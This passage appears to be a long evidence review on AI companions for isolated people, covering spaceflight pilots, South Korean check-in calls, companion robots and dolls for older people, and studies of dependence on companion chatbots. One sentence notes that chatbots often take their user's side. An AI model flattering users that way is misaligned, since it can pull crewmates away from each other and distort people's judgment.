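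At the International Astronautical Congress in October 2026, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues described an expanded, 12-month version of the study, with 60 participants and 30 minutes of conversation a day. They report that conversations grew longer over time and that participants felt less isolated, but their abstract gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. The 12 months are the length of the study, not of any participant's stay.

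Longer conversations are hard to interpret. People may have found COSMIC more helpful as it learned about them, or they may have had less and less to do. They might also have begun to rely on it in a way that would cause trouble later.

### Was COSMIC dull?

Participants also rated the experience of using COSMIC on scales from −3 to +3. It did well for ease of understanding (1.45), but scored −0.20 for stimulation (how exciting and engaging a system feels) and −0.45 for novelty. The last two scores are disappointing for a companion meant to relieve isolation, and they came after two weeks at most.

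The ratings don't quite establish that people found it dull. The questionnaire counts scores between −0.8 and 0.8 as neutral. With five raters who disagreed this much, the 95% interval for stimulation would run from about −1.7 to 1.3, or from clearly dull to fairly interesting.

In the adjective ratings, COSMIC scored 4.40 for "friendly" but only 2.20 for "warm" and 1.40 for "real". People seem to have found it friendly without feeling much warmth from it. It also scored only 2.20 for "trustworthy", although a separate trust questionnaire produced a more favourable result.

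Harmony, a language model for technical help, did much better. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) tested it with seven people on a two-week simulated Mars mission in Utah. Novelty declined over the sessions, but stimulation rose from 1.64 on the fourth day to 2.18 on the twelfth. This suggests a system can become familiar without becoming boring, perhaps because its users keep bringing it new problems.

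The comparison isn't entirely fair to COSMIC. Hilgers belonged to the crew, which may have made the others more generous. They also used Harmony in a few sessions with set questions, such as how to treat a dislocated shoulder, rather than making conversation with it every day. Even so, they came to rate it as less useful and felt less in control of it. Like CIMON, Harmony relied on a connection that a Mars crew wouldn't have. The team had built a version that ran on the local computer, but used an online model during the mission because it was faster and gave more relevant answers.

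### Diaries, chatbots and control

In the MIT thesis, Nguyen compared three ways for people to reflect on their lives: in a journal, with a chatbot, or alone first and then with the chatbot. People spent the most time and wrote the most when they did both. The participants were members of the public, and writing more doesn't necessarily mean feeling better, but the result suggests that a caretaker could let someone write in a diary alone before offering to discuss it.

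Nguyen's other two case studies deal with monitoring. One used COVID-19 pandemic data to model how people's traits, habits and social surroundings related to their mood and anxiety in isolation. It was meant to help identify which future private astronauts might be at risk. This means generalizing from people stuck at home to people in a spacecraft, though private astronauts may be more like the general public than career astronauts are.

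In the other, Nguyen tested whether software could classify the emotions in journals from a simulated mission. The simplest method looks words up in a list that marks them as positive or negative. Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, were better at detecting negative emotions, but overall, word lists performed about as well as the machine-learning methods. An operator might therefore prefer a word list for routine monitoring because a crew member can see which words led to a warning, although it would still miss a distressed person who writes "fine" every evening.

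Crews have firmer opinions about AI that controls equipment. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) describes a 2025 survey sent to 123 people at NASA, 73 in the astronaut office and 50 who take part in simulated missions. Of these, 27 started the survey and 25 finished it. Nobody preferred fully autonomous AI. Most wanted an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly everyone wanted a human to be able to override it at any time. In one scenario, 92% required the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. Every respondent wanted to help develop and train the system they would use.

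With 25 answers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points even if the respondents were typical, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. The four scenarios involved life support, routine checks, a faulty carbon dioxide scrubber and a punctured hull. None involved companionship, so the survey can't show whether astronauts want an AI to talk to. But it suggests they would object to a companion that could also control the air supply without asking them.

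### From two weeks to a year

None of these studies measured how an AI companion affected a crew's mood beyond two weeks. The closest longer example is an interactive media programme that six people used during eight months of isolation. According to *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment*, they found its modules on conflict and stress particularly helpful. However, the programme was a self-help course rather than a companion, and the paper's evidence is the users' opinion, not a measured benefit. Many of them also wanted to learn how to use the modules to help their crewmates. Used that way, such a tool would give crew members a reason to talk to each other.

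NASA has been similarly cautious. Alexandra Whitmire, a scientist in its Human Research Program, told Loeffler in 2023 that more research was needed before anyone could recommend AI as a countermeasure. She thought some crew members might value a safe sounding board, but that for many, contact with family and good relations within the crew would matter more. COSMIC's pilot results don't give much reason to change that assessment.

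A two-week mission is also too short to show how conversations with a companion would change over a year. At 20 minutes a day, two weeks adds up to less than five hours of conversation, and a year to more than 120. By the end of a year, the companion may have repeated the same advice dozens of times. Its long-term memory could make conversations richer, or it could keep bringing up a quarrel that the crew has forgotten.

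If a companion is dull after two weeks, many people will probably stop using it long before the year is over, but people with few alternatives may put up with more. Virtual-reality scenes bored staff at a Canadian military base, who had a cinema and a gym, but the HI-SEAS crews living in a dome liked the same scenes better. A person wintering alone might talk to a dull companion every day because there is nobody else, in which case heavy use would be poor evidence that it helped.

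Dullness may not matter much if the companion is meant for occasional use. Someone who wants to talk through a quarrel at three in the morning needs a patient listener more than an exciting one. A slightly dull companion is also less likely to keep a person from joining the others for dinner. If the operator responds to low ratings by making the companion as engaging as possible, it may solve the wrong problem and increase the risk of dependence. A better response would be to give the companion new topics from outside, such as questions from a school or a chess move from a crew member's brother.

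The operator should also plan for people to lose interest in talking to the companion. Silence doesn't prove that someone is well or unwell, so checks on sleep, health and safety have to work without conversation. Someone who stops the daily chat in month four should be able to start again in month nine without having to explain why they stopped.

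## Check-in calls and companion robots for older people living alone

The crews who tried COSMIC had it for two weeks. Tens of thousands of older people who live alone have had some kind of AI companion for months. Unlike the crews, most of them did not choose their isolation and don't know when it will end, but an ambulance can usually reach them. The companion's operator is often a local government, which may also decide how often a person visits.

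### CareCall

The South Korean internet company Naver launched CareCall in a district of Busan in November 2021, just after a new law required the authorities to prevent "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and may lie undiscovered for days. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the service. Once or twice a week, a chatbot with a female voice phones each person and talks for two or three minutes about everyday life. Software then rates five subjects (meals, sleep, general health, exercise and going out) as positive, negative or unknown, and raises an alert if the person mentions something like chest pain or trouble breathing. Staff can see the ratings on a web page and play the recording.

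In a 2022 pilot, Seoul offered the calls to 301 people in their forties, fifties and sixties, mostly on low incomes, because that age group had the city's highest share of lonely deaths. The city hired 14 part-time staff to monitor them. In most other places the users were older, and in some of those places welfare officers did the monitoring themselves. By August 2024 CareCall had 30,000 users in 128 cities, counties and districts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone*.

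Some of the Seoul users found the calls a relief. One said that friends who call might suggest dinner, which is uncomfortable to turn down when depressed, whereas an AI system has no feelings to hurt. Others found the calls impersonal because the chatbot forgot things like a bad back from one week to the next. It also made mistakes, once telling someone that it hoped they would stay healthy so as not to burden their family. These accounts probably make the service look better than it is, since the users had missed few calls and several of the researchers worked for Naver.

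Naver gave CareCall a long-term memory in September 2022. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 66 people who had the new version with 81 who had the old one, over 1,252 calls. Details about health problems came up 59 times per 100 calls with memory and 27 times without. One woman said in her first call that she ached all over because she was old, and that it was hard to list everything. By the tenth, she had told the chatbot that she had insomnia, asthma and heart disease and needed a joint replacement she couldn't afford.

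Memory probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The researchers dropped 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never referred back to anything they had said. The chatbot has less to remember when someone says little, so this may have removed the quietest users from one group only. Memory also had drawbacks. Calls end after at most 15 exchanges, and people who talked more about their illnesses talked less about walks and exercise. Some were also less engaged when the chatbot kept asking about chronic complaints.

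### ElliQ and Hyodol

ElliQ, a robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is about the size of a small table lamp. It has no face, but it swivels, nods and lights up as it talks, and it often starts the conversation. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a woman in Maryland whose robot asks how she slept and, in the evening, how her day was. It also remembers her cat's name. ElliQ can remind people to drink water and take medicine, make video calls, and check blood pressure and heart rate. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) reports that New York State's Office for the Aging had placed about 750 of its roughly 900 robots by March 2026.

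The office and the company say that ElliQ reduced loneliness by 95%. They can't mean scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, because even the loneliest possible person could improve by only 75%. More likely, 95% of the people they asked said they felt less lonely. How many people they asked is also unclear. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a pilot with more than 800 people, but a month later Fortune (2023) reported that only a little over 300 had received a robot. According to Small's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (2026), the figure covers people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it excludes anyone who stopped sooner. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) adds that people used it more than 30 times a day, which shows that they were willing to talk to it but not that they were less lonely.

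Hyodol is a soft Korean doll, about 50 centimetres tall, that plays the part of a grandchild. When its owner comes home, it may say, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) explains that its makers designed it to seem to need its user. Many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them. The idea is clever, but a woman who believes the doll is waiting for her also has a reason to stay at home.

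Each day Hyodol asks about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep. It plays songs and quizzes, responds to stroking, and asks people to hold its hand once they have taken their pills. An app sends what the doll records to relatives or guardians and to local welfare centres. TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* reports that close to 15,000 of the dolls are in use.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 rural users, 93% of whom lived alone, for about six months. Their average loneliness score fell from 44.0 to 41.3, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. But there was no comparison group, and the users were also receiving home care and video interviews about their mental health. They also completed the first questionnaires between December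 and March and the second between July and November, and many people feel better when it's warm enough to go out.

The people who started the most chats with Hyodol improved the most, which could mean that chatting helps or that people chat more as they recover. The researchers found no significant change among 14 users with clinically diagnosed depression. That group is too small to rule out a benefit, but the result is a good reason not to offer the doll in place of treatment.

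### Trials with a comparison group

Most of the evidence in this field comes from user satisfaction surveys and before-and-after studies. In CareCall's Busan pilot, 90% of users said they felt comforted. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* reports that 80 people with dementia had fewer depressive symptoms and better memory scores after 31 weeks of its calls. But people often do better on a memory test the second time they take it, and someone can enjoy a call without being less lonely the next day.

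Randomised trials are more reliable but have mostly been small and short. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight of them, with 611 participants. The AI systems reduced depressive symptoms slightly, by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.48). For loneliness, the interval ran from an enormous benefit of 2.57 to a large harm of 1.23, so these trials provide almost no evidence about the effect. None lasted longer than 12 weeks. Several tested something very different from a check-in call, such as computerised cognitive training or companion robots for people with dementia.

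*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in and around Tokyo in which half of a group of lonely people living alone received a small talking robot called BOCCO emo. Human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies, so the trial is better evidence for human attention delivered through a robot than for AI. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen by 3.7 points in those with the robot and by 0.6 in the rest. The difference of 3.1 points was less than half of the seven points the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial.

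Phone calls from people have a better record. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* describes a Hong Kong trial in which retired volunteers rang lonely older people who lived alone and were short of money. Some volunteers encouraged them to take up rewarding activities, others taught mindfulness, and a third group just made friendly calls. Sylvia (2026) reports in *Telephone-Based Behavioral Interventions Reduce Loneliness in Older Adults* that the two structured programmes reduced loneliness, with benefits lasting up to 12 months.

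A better test of AI calls is coming. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025) registers a 400-person Korean trial of twice-weekly AI calls from a system other than CareCall. The main outcome is loneliness. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, and the researchers intend to publish by March 2027.

### From a warning sign to a visit

A check-in call protects people only if somebody acts on what they say. Suppose a man tells CareCall that he felt dizzy getting out of bed, and the chatbot asks whether he has seen a doctor. After the call, the software puts an alert on the web page, and a staff member listens to the recording and phones him. If what he tells the staff member is worrying, they report it to the welfare officers responsible for him, who can visit or arrange care.

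This process is slow when the sign of trouble is an unanswered call. Officers contact people who miss a certain number of calls in a row. If that number is two and the calls are weekly, a man who collapses just after one call could lie on the floor for two weeks. Many of the Seoul users feared this and wanted CareCall to ring the emergency services itself. Its developers refused because they didn't trust it to catch every emergency and didn't want to promise that it would.

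The process can also fail at the last step, arranging help. One Seoul user kept telling the chatbot that they were ill, couldn't afford a doctor and wanted to talk to a person who could help. The chatbot could only suggest seeing a doctor. The part-time staff had no power to arrange help either, so they passed such requests on. In one case, public officers who read the call logs themselves signed a user up for free lunches.

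Other systems contact help directly. On the Korean island of Jeju, according to Smart City Korea (2024), speakers in people's homes recognise phrases such as "Help me" and call the emergency number. When a New York widow fell in her TV room, her ElliQ detected her call and rang a neighbour, then her daughter in another state. She was shaken but unhurt. Both designs save time, but a false alarm sends an ambulance or a frightened neighbour to someone who is well.

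### False alarms among 1,000 users

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. The proportion of alerts that are real is:

(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of calls in which the person has an emergency, s is the proportion of those emergencies that the system detects, and f is the proportion of all other calls that set off an alert.

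An early version of CareCall asked quarantined people about fever and breathing problems during the pandemic. *CareCall* (2020) reports one missed case and a false positive rate of 0.9%, which is a realistic value for f. Suppose a town rings 1,000 people once a week, one call in 1,000 reaches someone in an emergency, and the system detects 90% of these emergencies. (The last two figures are assumptions.) The table also includes a version in which the system asks a follow-up question before alerting anyone. This question eliminates 80% of the false alarms, but 5% of the people in real trouble say they are fine.

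| In one year | Alert goes straight to staff | System asks a question first |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 52 | 52 |
| Real alerts | 47 | 44 |
| False alerts | 468 | 94 |
| Missed emergencies | 5 | 8 |
| Proportion of alerts that are real | 1 in 11 | 1 in 3 |

Asking the question prevents 374 false alerts but leads to two or three more missed emergencies. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how staff respond to an alert. If a staff member spends ten minutes on the phone for each one, the 515 alerts in the first column take less than two hours a week, and the town should probably do without the question. If an ambulance goes out for every alert, the town badly needs the question. If emergencies were ten times rarer, only about one alert in 100 would be real without the question, and staff might stop taking alerts seriously.

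Constant monitoring would produce far more false alarms. A sensor that checked each of the 1,000 people once an hour, with the same 0.9% error rate, would raise about 1,500 a week. The error rate for open conversation may also be higher than 0.9%, because an answer to "Do you have a fever?" is easier to interpret than a rambling account of a bad night.

### When nobody can come

All these systems depend on somebody who can reach the person's home. A Mars crew or a lone station keeper in a storm has no such person, and no study has tested escalation in those conditions, so applying these lessons there is an inference.

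In a crew, the caretaker's first alert would go to a crewmate. If it checked six people every day for 400 days with the same error rate, it would raise about 22 false alarms, or one every 18 or 19 days. After ten of these, a crewmate may be slow to respond to the next, so here too the caretaker should ask the person before alerting anyone, unless they may be unable to answer. It also needs treatment steps that the crew and their doctors agreed on before departure, because advice from Earth may arrive too late. Ground staff can't treat a missed message as CareCall's staff treat a missed call, because a broken antenna could stop a healthy crew's messages.

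For someone alone, the caretaker's questions and advice may be the only immediate help. It helps to set a lower threshold for telling people about a problem than for sending a rescue party, because an unnecessary message takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, whereas an unnecessary winter rescue could kill the rescuers. The caretaker should report a doubtful symptom earlier than it would in Seoul, especially where a rescue could take weeks, and leave the decision about a rescue to people. An early report of Byrd's headaches would have given the men at the main base more time to plan.

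### Do the machines replace people?

The main objection to these systems is that they give families and public services an excuse to stay away. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommended Hyodol to a 78-year-old woman named Bang Chun-ja, told The Star that the doll had eased depression in people living alone, but worried that it could further reduce human contact. Bang says the doll is better than her daughter, who lives far away and may visit less if she hears that often enough.

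Public services have an obvious motive to cut back. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* links South Korea's subsidies for such technology to a shortage of care workers. In the Japanese city of Izumo, CareCall makes up for a staff shortage by taking over repetitive tasks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026). Those tasks may include the conversations that older people value most.

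South Korea's public care service could easily replace human calls with AI calls. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of a Pressure Sensor–Based Exergame* describes the service's standard as two phone calls and one home visit a week, from a caregiver who works 25 hours a week and looks after up to 12 people. A full caseload leaves about two hours a week per person. The CareCall staff interviewed in Seoul worked 16 hours a week and monitored 20 to 28 people each, or 34 to 48 minutes per person. An official who needs to save money could conclude that two AI calls are as good as two human ones, and then question whether the visit is needed.

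Defenders of the technology reply that the alternative is often no contact. The Seoul staff spoke to people who cried when somebody rang, and to one who said nobody else had called recently. A staff member with 26 people to monitor doubted that she could have rung them all twice a week. The AI calls in that pilot didn't replace any calls from public officers, although Jo and colleagues attribute this partly to the pilot's short length. The Tokyo trial also found no significant change in how often people saw or spoke to friends and relatives, but four weeks is too short to show whether families gradually call or visit less.

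This reply is convincing for a person whom nobody rings today, but much less so for planning next year's budget, because a town that buys AI calls may never hire the staff it would otherwise have needed. It also overlooks people the calls don't reach. *Who is left behind?*, by Choi, Khor and colleagues, covers 2,990 people in a rural Korean district who had agreed to receive CareCall. About 335 of them (11.2%) never answered a call in three months. People with lower incomes or more difficulty with daily tasks were more likely never to answer. If the district had replaced human calls with AI ones, it would have lost touch with some of the people who most needed a visit. But people who lived alone or had more depressive symptoms tended to answer more often, so the service reaches many of those it is for.

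In Busan, by contrast, home sensors watch for trouble around the clock, which no person could do, and welfare professionals make the weekly calls, so residents still talk to a human. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) is expanding the programme to 750 households.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure human contact, which most of these studies did not do. The Korean trial due to report by March 2027 adds AI calls to the usual visits and calls, so it can show whether the AI calls help, but not what happens when the visits stop. To find that out, researchers could assign some districts to human calls, some to AI calls and some to both, keep home visits the same everywhere, and run the trial for at least a year. They would compare loneliness and how long people in trouble waited for help.

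Existing records could show whether services are already withdrawing. More than half of South Korea's local governments have adopted CareCall, at different times, so researchers could compare districts that have it with districts that don't yet. After adoption, home visits and staff hours per person should fall relative to the other districts if the objection is right, and hold steady or shift towards the people the calls flag if the defenders are right. Families are harder to study, but with permission, researchers could count how often sons and daughters phone in the year before and the year after a doll or robot arrives.

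## Dependence on companion chatbots

Families and councils may visit less once a machine keeps someone company, but the person can also come to depend on it. An astronaut may come home missing the AI on board. Most of the evidence on this dependence comes from students, paid online participants and users of commercial apps, who could generally see other people if they wanted to, so applying it to someone who can't is an inference.

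### Reliance, attachment and dependence

A person relies on a companion when they regularly turn to it for comfort or advice. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider this harmless in itself, but call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or weakens the person's control over their own life. Their annotators read 114 conversations that adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5%. So at most a sixth of the conversations with signs of overreliance also showed evidence of harm. More may have involved harm, because a transcript reveals only the harm that a user mentions.

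In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) lists four signs of attachment, or an emotional bond, to an AI companion: people try to stay close to it, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to go out and do other things. The last sign is what makes a bond good for someone, and De Freitas says it has the weakest evidence so far.

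A person can rely on a companion chatbot, or be attached to it, without being dependent on it. A station keeper who talks to a companion every evening relies on it, and if he would miss it, he is also attached to it. He is dependent if he gets home and stops answering his friends because the companion is easier company.

Researchers measure reliance by asking, for instance, whether people act on a chatbot's advice or want to discuss problems with it between sessions. They measure attachment by asking how sad people feel when the conversations end. Dependence is harder to measure because it shows up in the rest of a person's life. In a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, those who used a chatbot for emotional support grew more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

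Some of the usual warning signs of dependence don't work for people who are isolated. Confiding only in an AI is worrying in someone with family nearby, but in a man spending the winter alone it may only mean that he has nobody else to tell.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked people's attachment to an AI as it formed. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold to warm in even steps, which the researchers set by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, confided and showed interest in the person, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

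Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and a habit looks unhealthy when people want it more while liking it less. In a month-long chatbot study, participants rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants felt less and less understood, yet their sadness when the conversations ended rose in all groups, and rose faster with warmer versions. After the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

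Sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while liking for it fell in 23.0% of participants, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. This is below the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%. The comparison between groups is more informative. One more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

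Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most measures, so a caretaker can probably remember a person's life without making them much more attached. People also judge a warm companion too favourably at first, so an operator that chose one after a week's trial would be relying on the period when it looks best.

### Trials that compared chatbots with something else

Kirk's participants all talked to an AI system, so we don't know whether they would have been better off doing something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought their daily task had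 on their relationships.

The Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one week and after two, but not by the end. A companion that made people want company more might benefit somebody who can ring a friend, but it would make isolation harder to bear for somebody who can't.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had continued after the trial ended, compared with 40 (62%) of the word-game players. By this measure, Replika was less habit-forming than the word games. But habitual use is not the same as dependence, and people who joined a study for pay may have had little use for a companion.

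UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced negative mood more than the journal did.

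De Freitas points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend and introduce other friends, which may account for much of the benefit. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companion chatbots could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and whether the topics were personal. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic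 use. But Guingrich and Graziano, summarising the results, write that people who spent longer with the chatbot were slightly lonelier, saw others slightly less and were slightly more dependent on it.

Some results are more positive. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Replika users were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The comparison group had health education and access to counselling, which makes the result more impressive. De Freitas also cites experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. Each day's conversation brought relief again, but the effect did not build up over the week.

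### Surveys over a year

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed people who were free to use chatbots as they wished. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries answered at least one of four surveys over a year, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

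In one survey, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those whose use rose tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Isolation and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other, but the link from use to later isolation rests on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

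*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, of whom 108 had stopped using it. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be more intensive users a year later, and to confide in them more and use them more for company. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start.

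### Why trials and surveys disagree

The trials mostly suggest that companions do little lasting harm or good, but in the long surveys, heavier users tended to feel worse. One reason may be that people in the trials used companions less. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours in total. The Character.AI users reported averages of very roughly half an hour a day, and half of them had been on the platform for more than a year when the study began. A harm that takes months to develop would not appear in the trials.

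The other main reason is self-selection. Trials assign companions at random, but in ordinary life lonely people are more likely to seek one out, so users would be lonelier than non-users even if companions had no effect. In the MIT and OpenAI trial of 981 people, the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while personality, social network size and problematic use helped explain it.

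Folk and Dunn's repeated surveys partly address self-selection because they track changes over time. But they can't rule out another cause, such as deepening depression, that first leads a person to use the chatbot and later makes them feel more isolated.

Dropout also distorts the Character.AI results. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but these averages are not directly comparable, because the second includes only the people who returned, who had been less happy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their main analyses for dropout, but this cannot fully account for differences they did not measure.

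A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to recruit people who already use companion chatbots heavily and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for six months.

This evidence does not establish a single effect, but some conclusions are reasonable. Using a companion chatbot for a few minutes a day probably does most people little lasting harm. Some people who are already lonely use companions heavily, and a few may become lonelier as a result. An isolated crew member or station keeper might use a companion as heavily as the Character.AI users did, but because of where he lives rather than because he struggles to make friends. His risk may therefore be lower than the surveys suggest but higher than the short trials suggest.

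### Crowding out in the Character.AI study

Zhang and colleagues tested whether crowding out could explain the lower wellbeing. At follow-up they asked people how long they spent each day with others in person. They then estimated two links, measured in standard deviations. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect association between chatbot use and wellbeing, the part that runs through time with people:

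−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

In other words, somebody whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. The team repeated the analysis with two other measures of use:

| Measure of chatbot use | Link with time spent with people | Indirect association with wellbeing | Remaining direct association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
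| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The last column shows the association that remains after allowing for time with people. None of those three figures is statistically significant, whereas all the indirect ones are, but this is because the remaining associations are measured less precisely. They are more than twice as large as the indirect ones. Taken at face value, reduced contact accounts for a little under a third of the total association, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that it mainly explains why heavy users feel worse.

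The order of events is also uncertain. The first survey did not measure time spent with people, so the study can't show that this time fell after chatbot use rose. The figures would look the same if people saw less of their friends because those friends had moved away, felt worse, and then turned to a chatbot for company.

### When there is nobody to see

A man alone at a polar station has no human contact for a companion chatbot to displace. If companions did harm only by displacing human contact, he could talk to one all evening without losing anything. Only the direct association would remain, and it is small and not significant (−0.06).

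This is less reassuring than it seems. The published p-value of 0.074 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.01 for that figure, so the true association could be zero or twice the estimate. The estimate also comes from people who had others to see, and nobody knows whether it would be the same for people who have no one to see.

The study counted only time spent face to face, so it would not have included Evgenia Kostikova's almost daily phone calls with her mother from Kanin Nos. Live calls are impossible on a Mars mission, so family contact consists entirely of messages. A person can easily put off replying to them when a companion chatbot responds at once. Messages home could become shorter and less frequent without any change in the hours spent face to face.

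People isolated as a crew can also lose each other's company. Each of six people in a habitat may find it easier to discuss the day with a chatbot than with a tired colleague, particularly if the chatbot takes their side, as chatbots often do.

Some effects may appear only after the isolation ends. After a year with a companion that never interrupts and remembers everything, a person may find it hard work to be with friends who interrupt him and have forgotten what he told them before he left. This worry is plausible but has no evidence behind it, because none of these studies followed anyone from isolation back into ordinary life. People coming home from long isolation may find company tiring anyway, so a study would need a comparison group that was also isolated but had no companion.

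### The case for full companionship

When nobody else is available, there is a good case for giving a person the warmest companion they want. In the UBC trial, Sam improved mood without making people less lonely. For a person with 300 evenings alone on the ice, making each one a little better is worth something even if the loneliness remains, though the same result may seem poor in a city full of other students. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn similarly compares chatbots to a snack that a starving person should eat when there is nothing else, but that shouldn't replace better food.

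A cold chatbot can hurt people too. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. An operator that makes a companion distant to prevent attachment may only make it unpleasant. An adult who has agreed to spend a winter alone can also reasonably decide how to spend the evenings.

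The evidence for this case is weaker than the argument. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, studied 467 people who used AI for social purposes. Those with closer bonds were much more likely to feel that the relationship met their need for closeness, but closer bonds were only weakly associated with general loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who turned to companion chatbots for emotional support. These people resemble a housebound pensioner more than the students do, though self-selection could explain their results too. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

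### The case for steering towards people

Others argue that a companion should always direct its user towards human contact. Very few people are completely cut off, and even a letter that takes a week to arrive comes from somebody who knows them. The UBC researchers also noticed that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. A companion has no troubles of its own, so it can only offer its user the chance to give support by pretending to need it.

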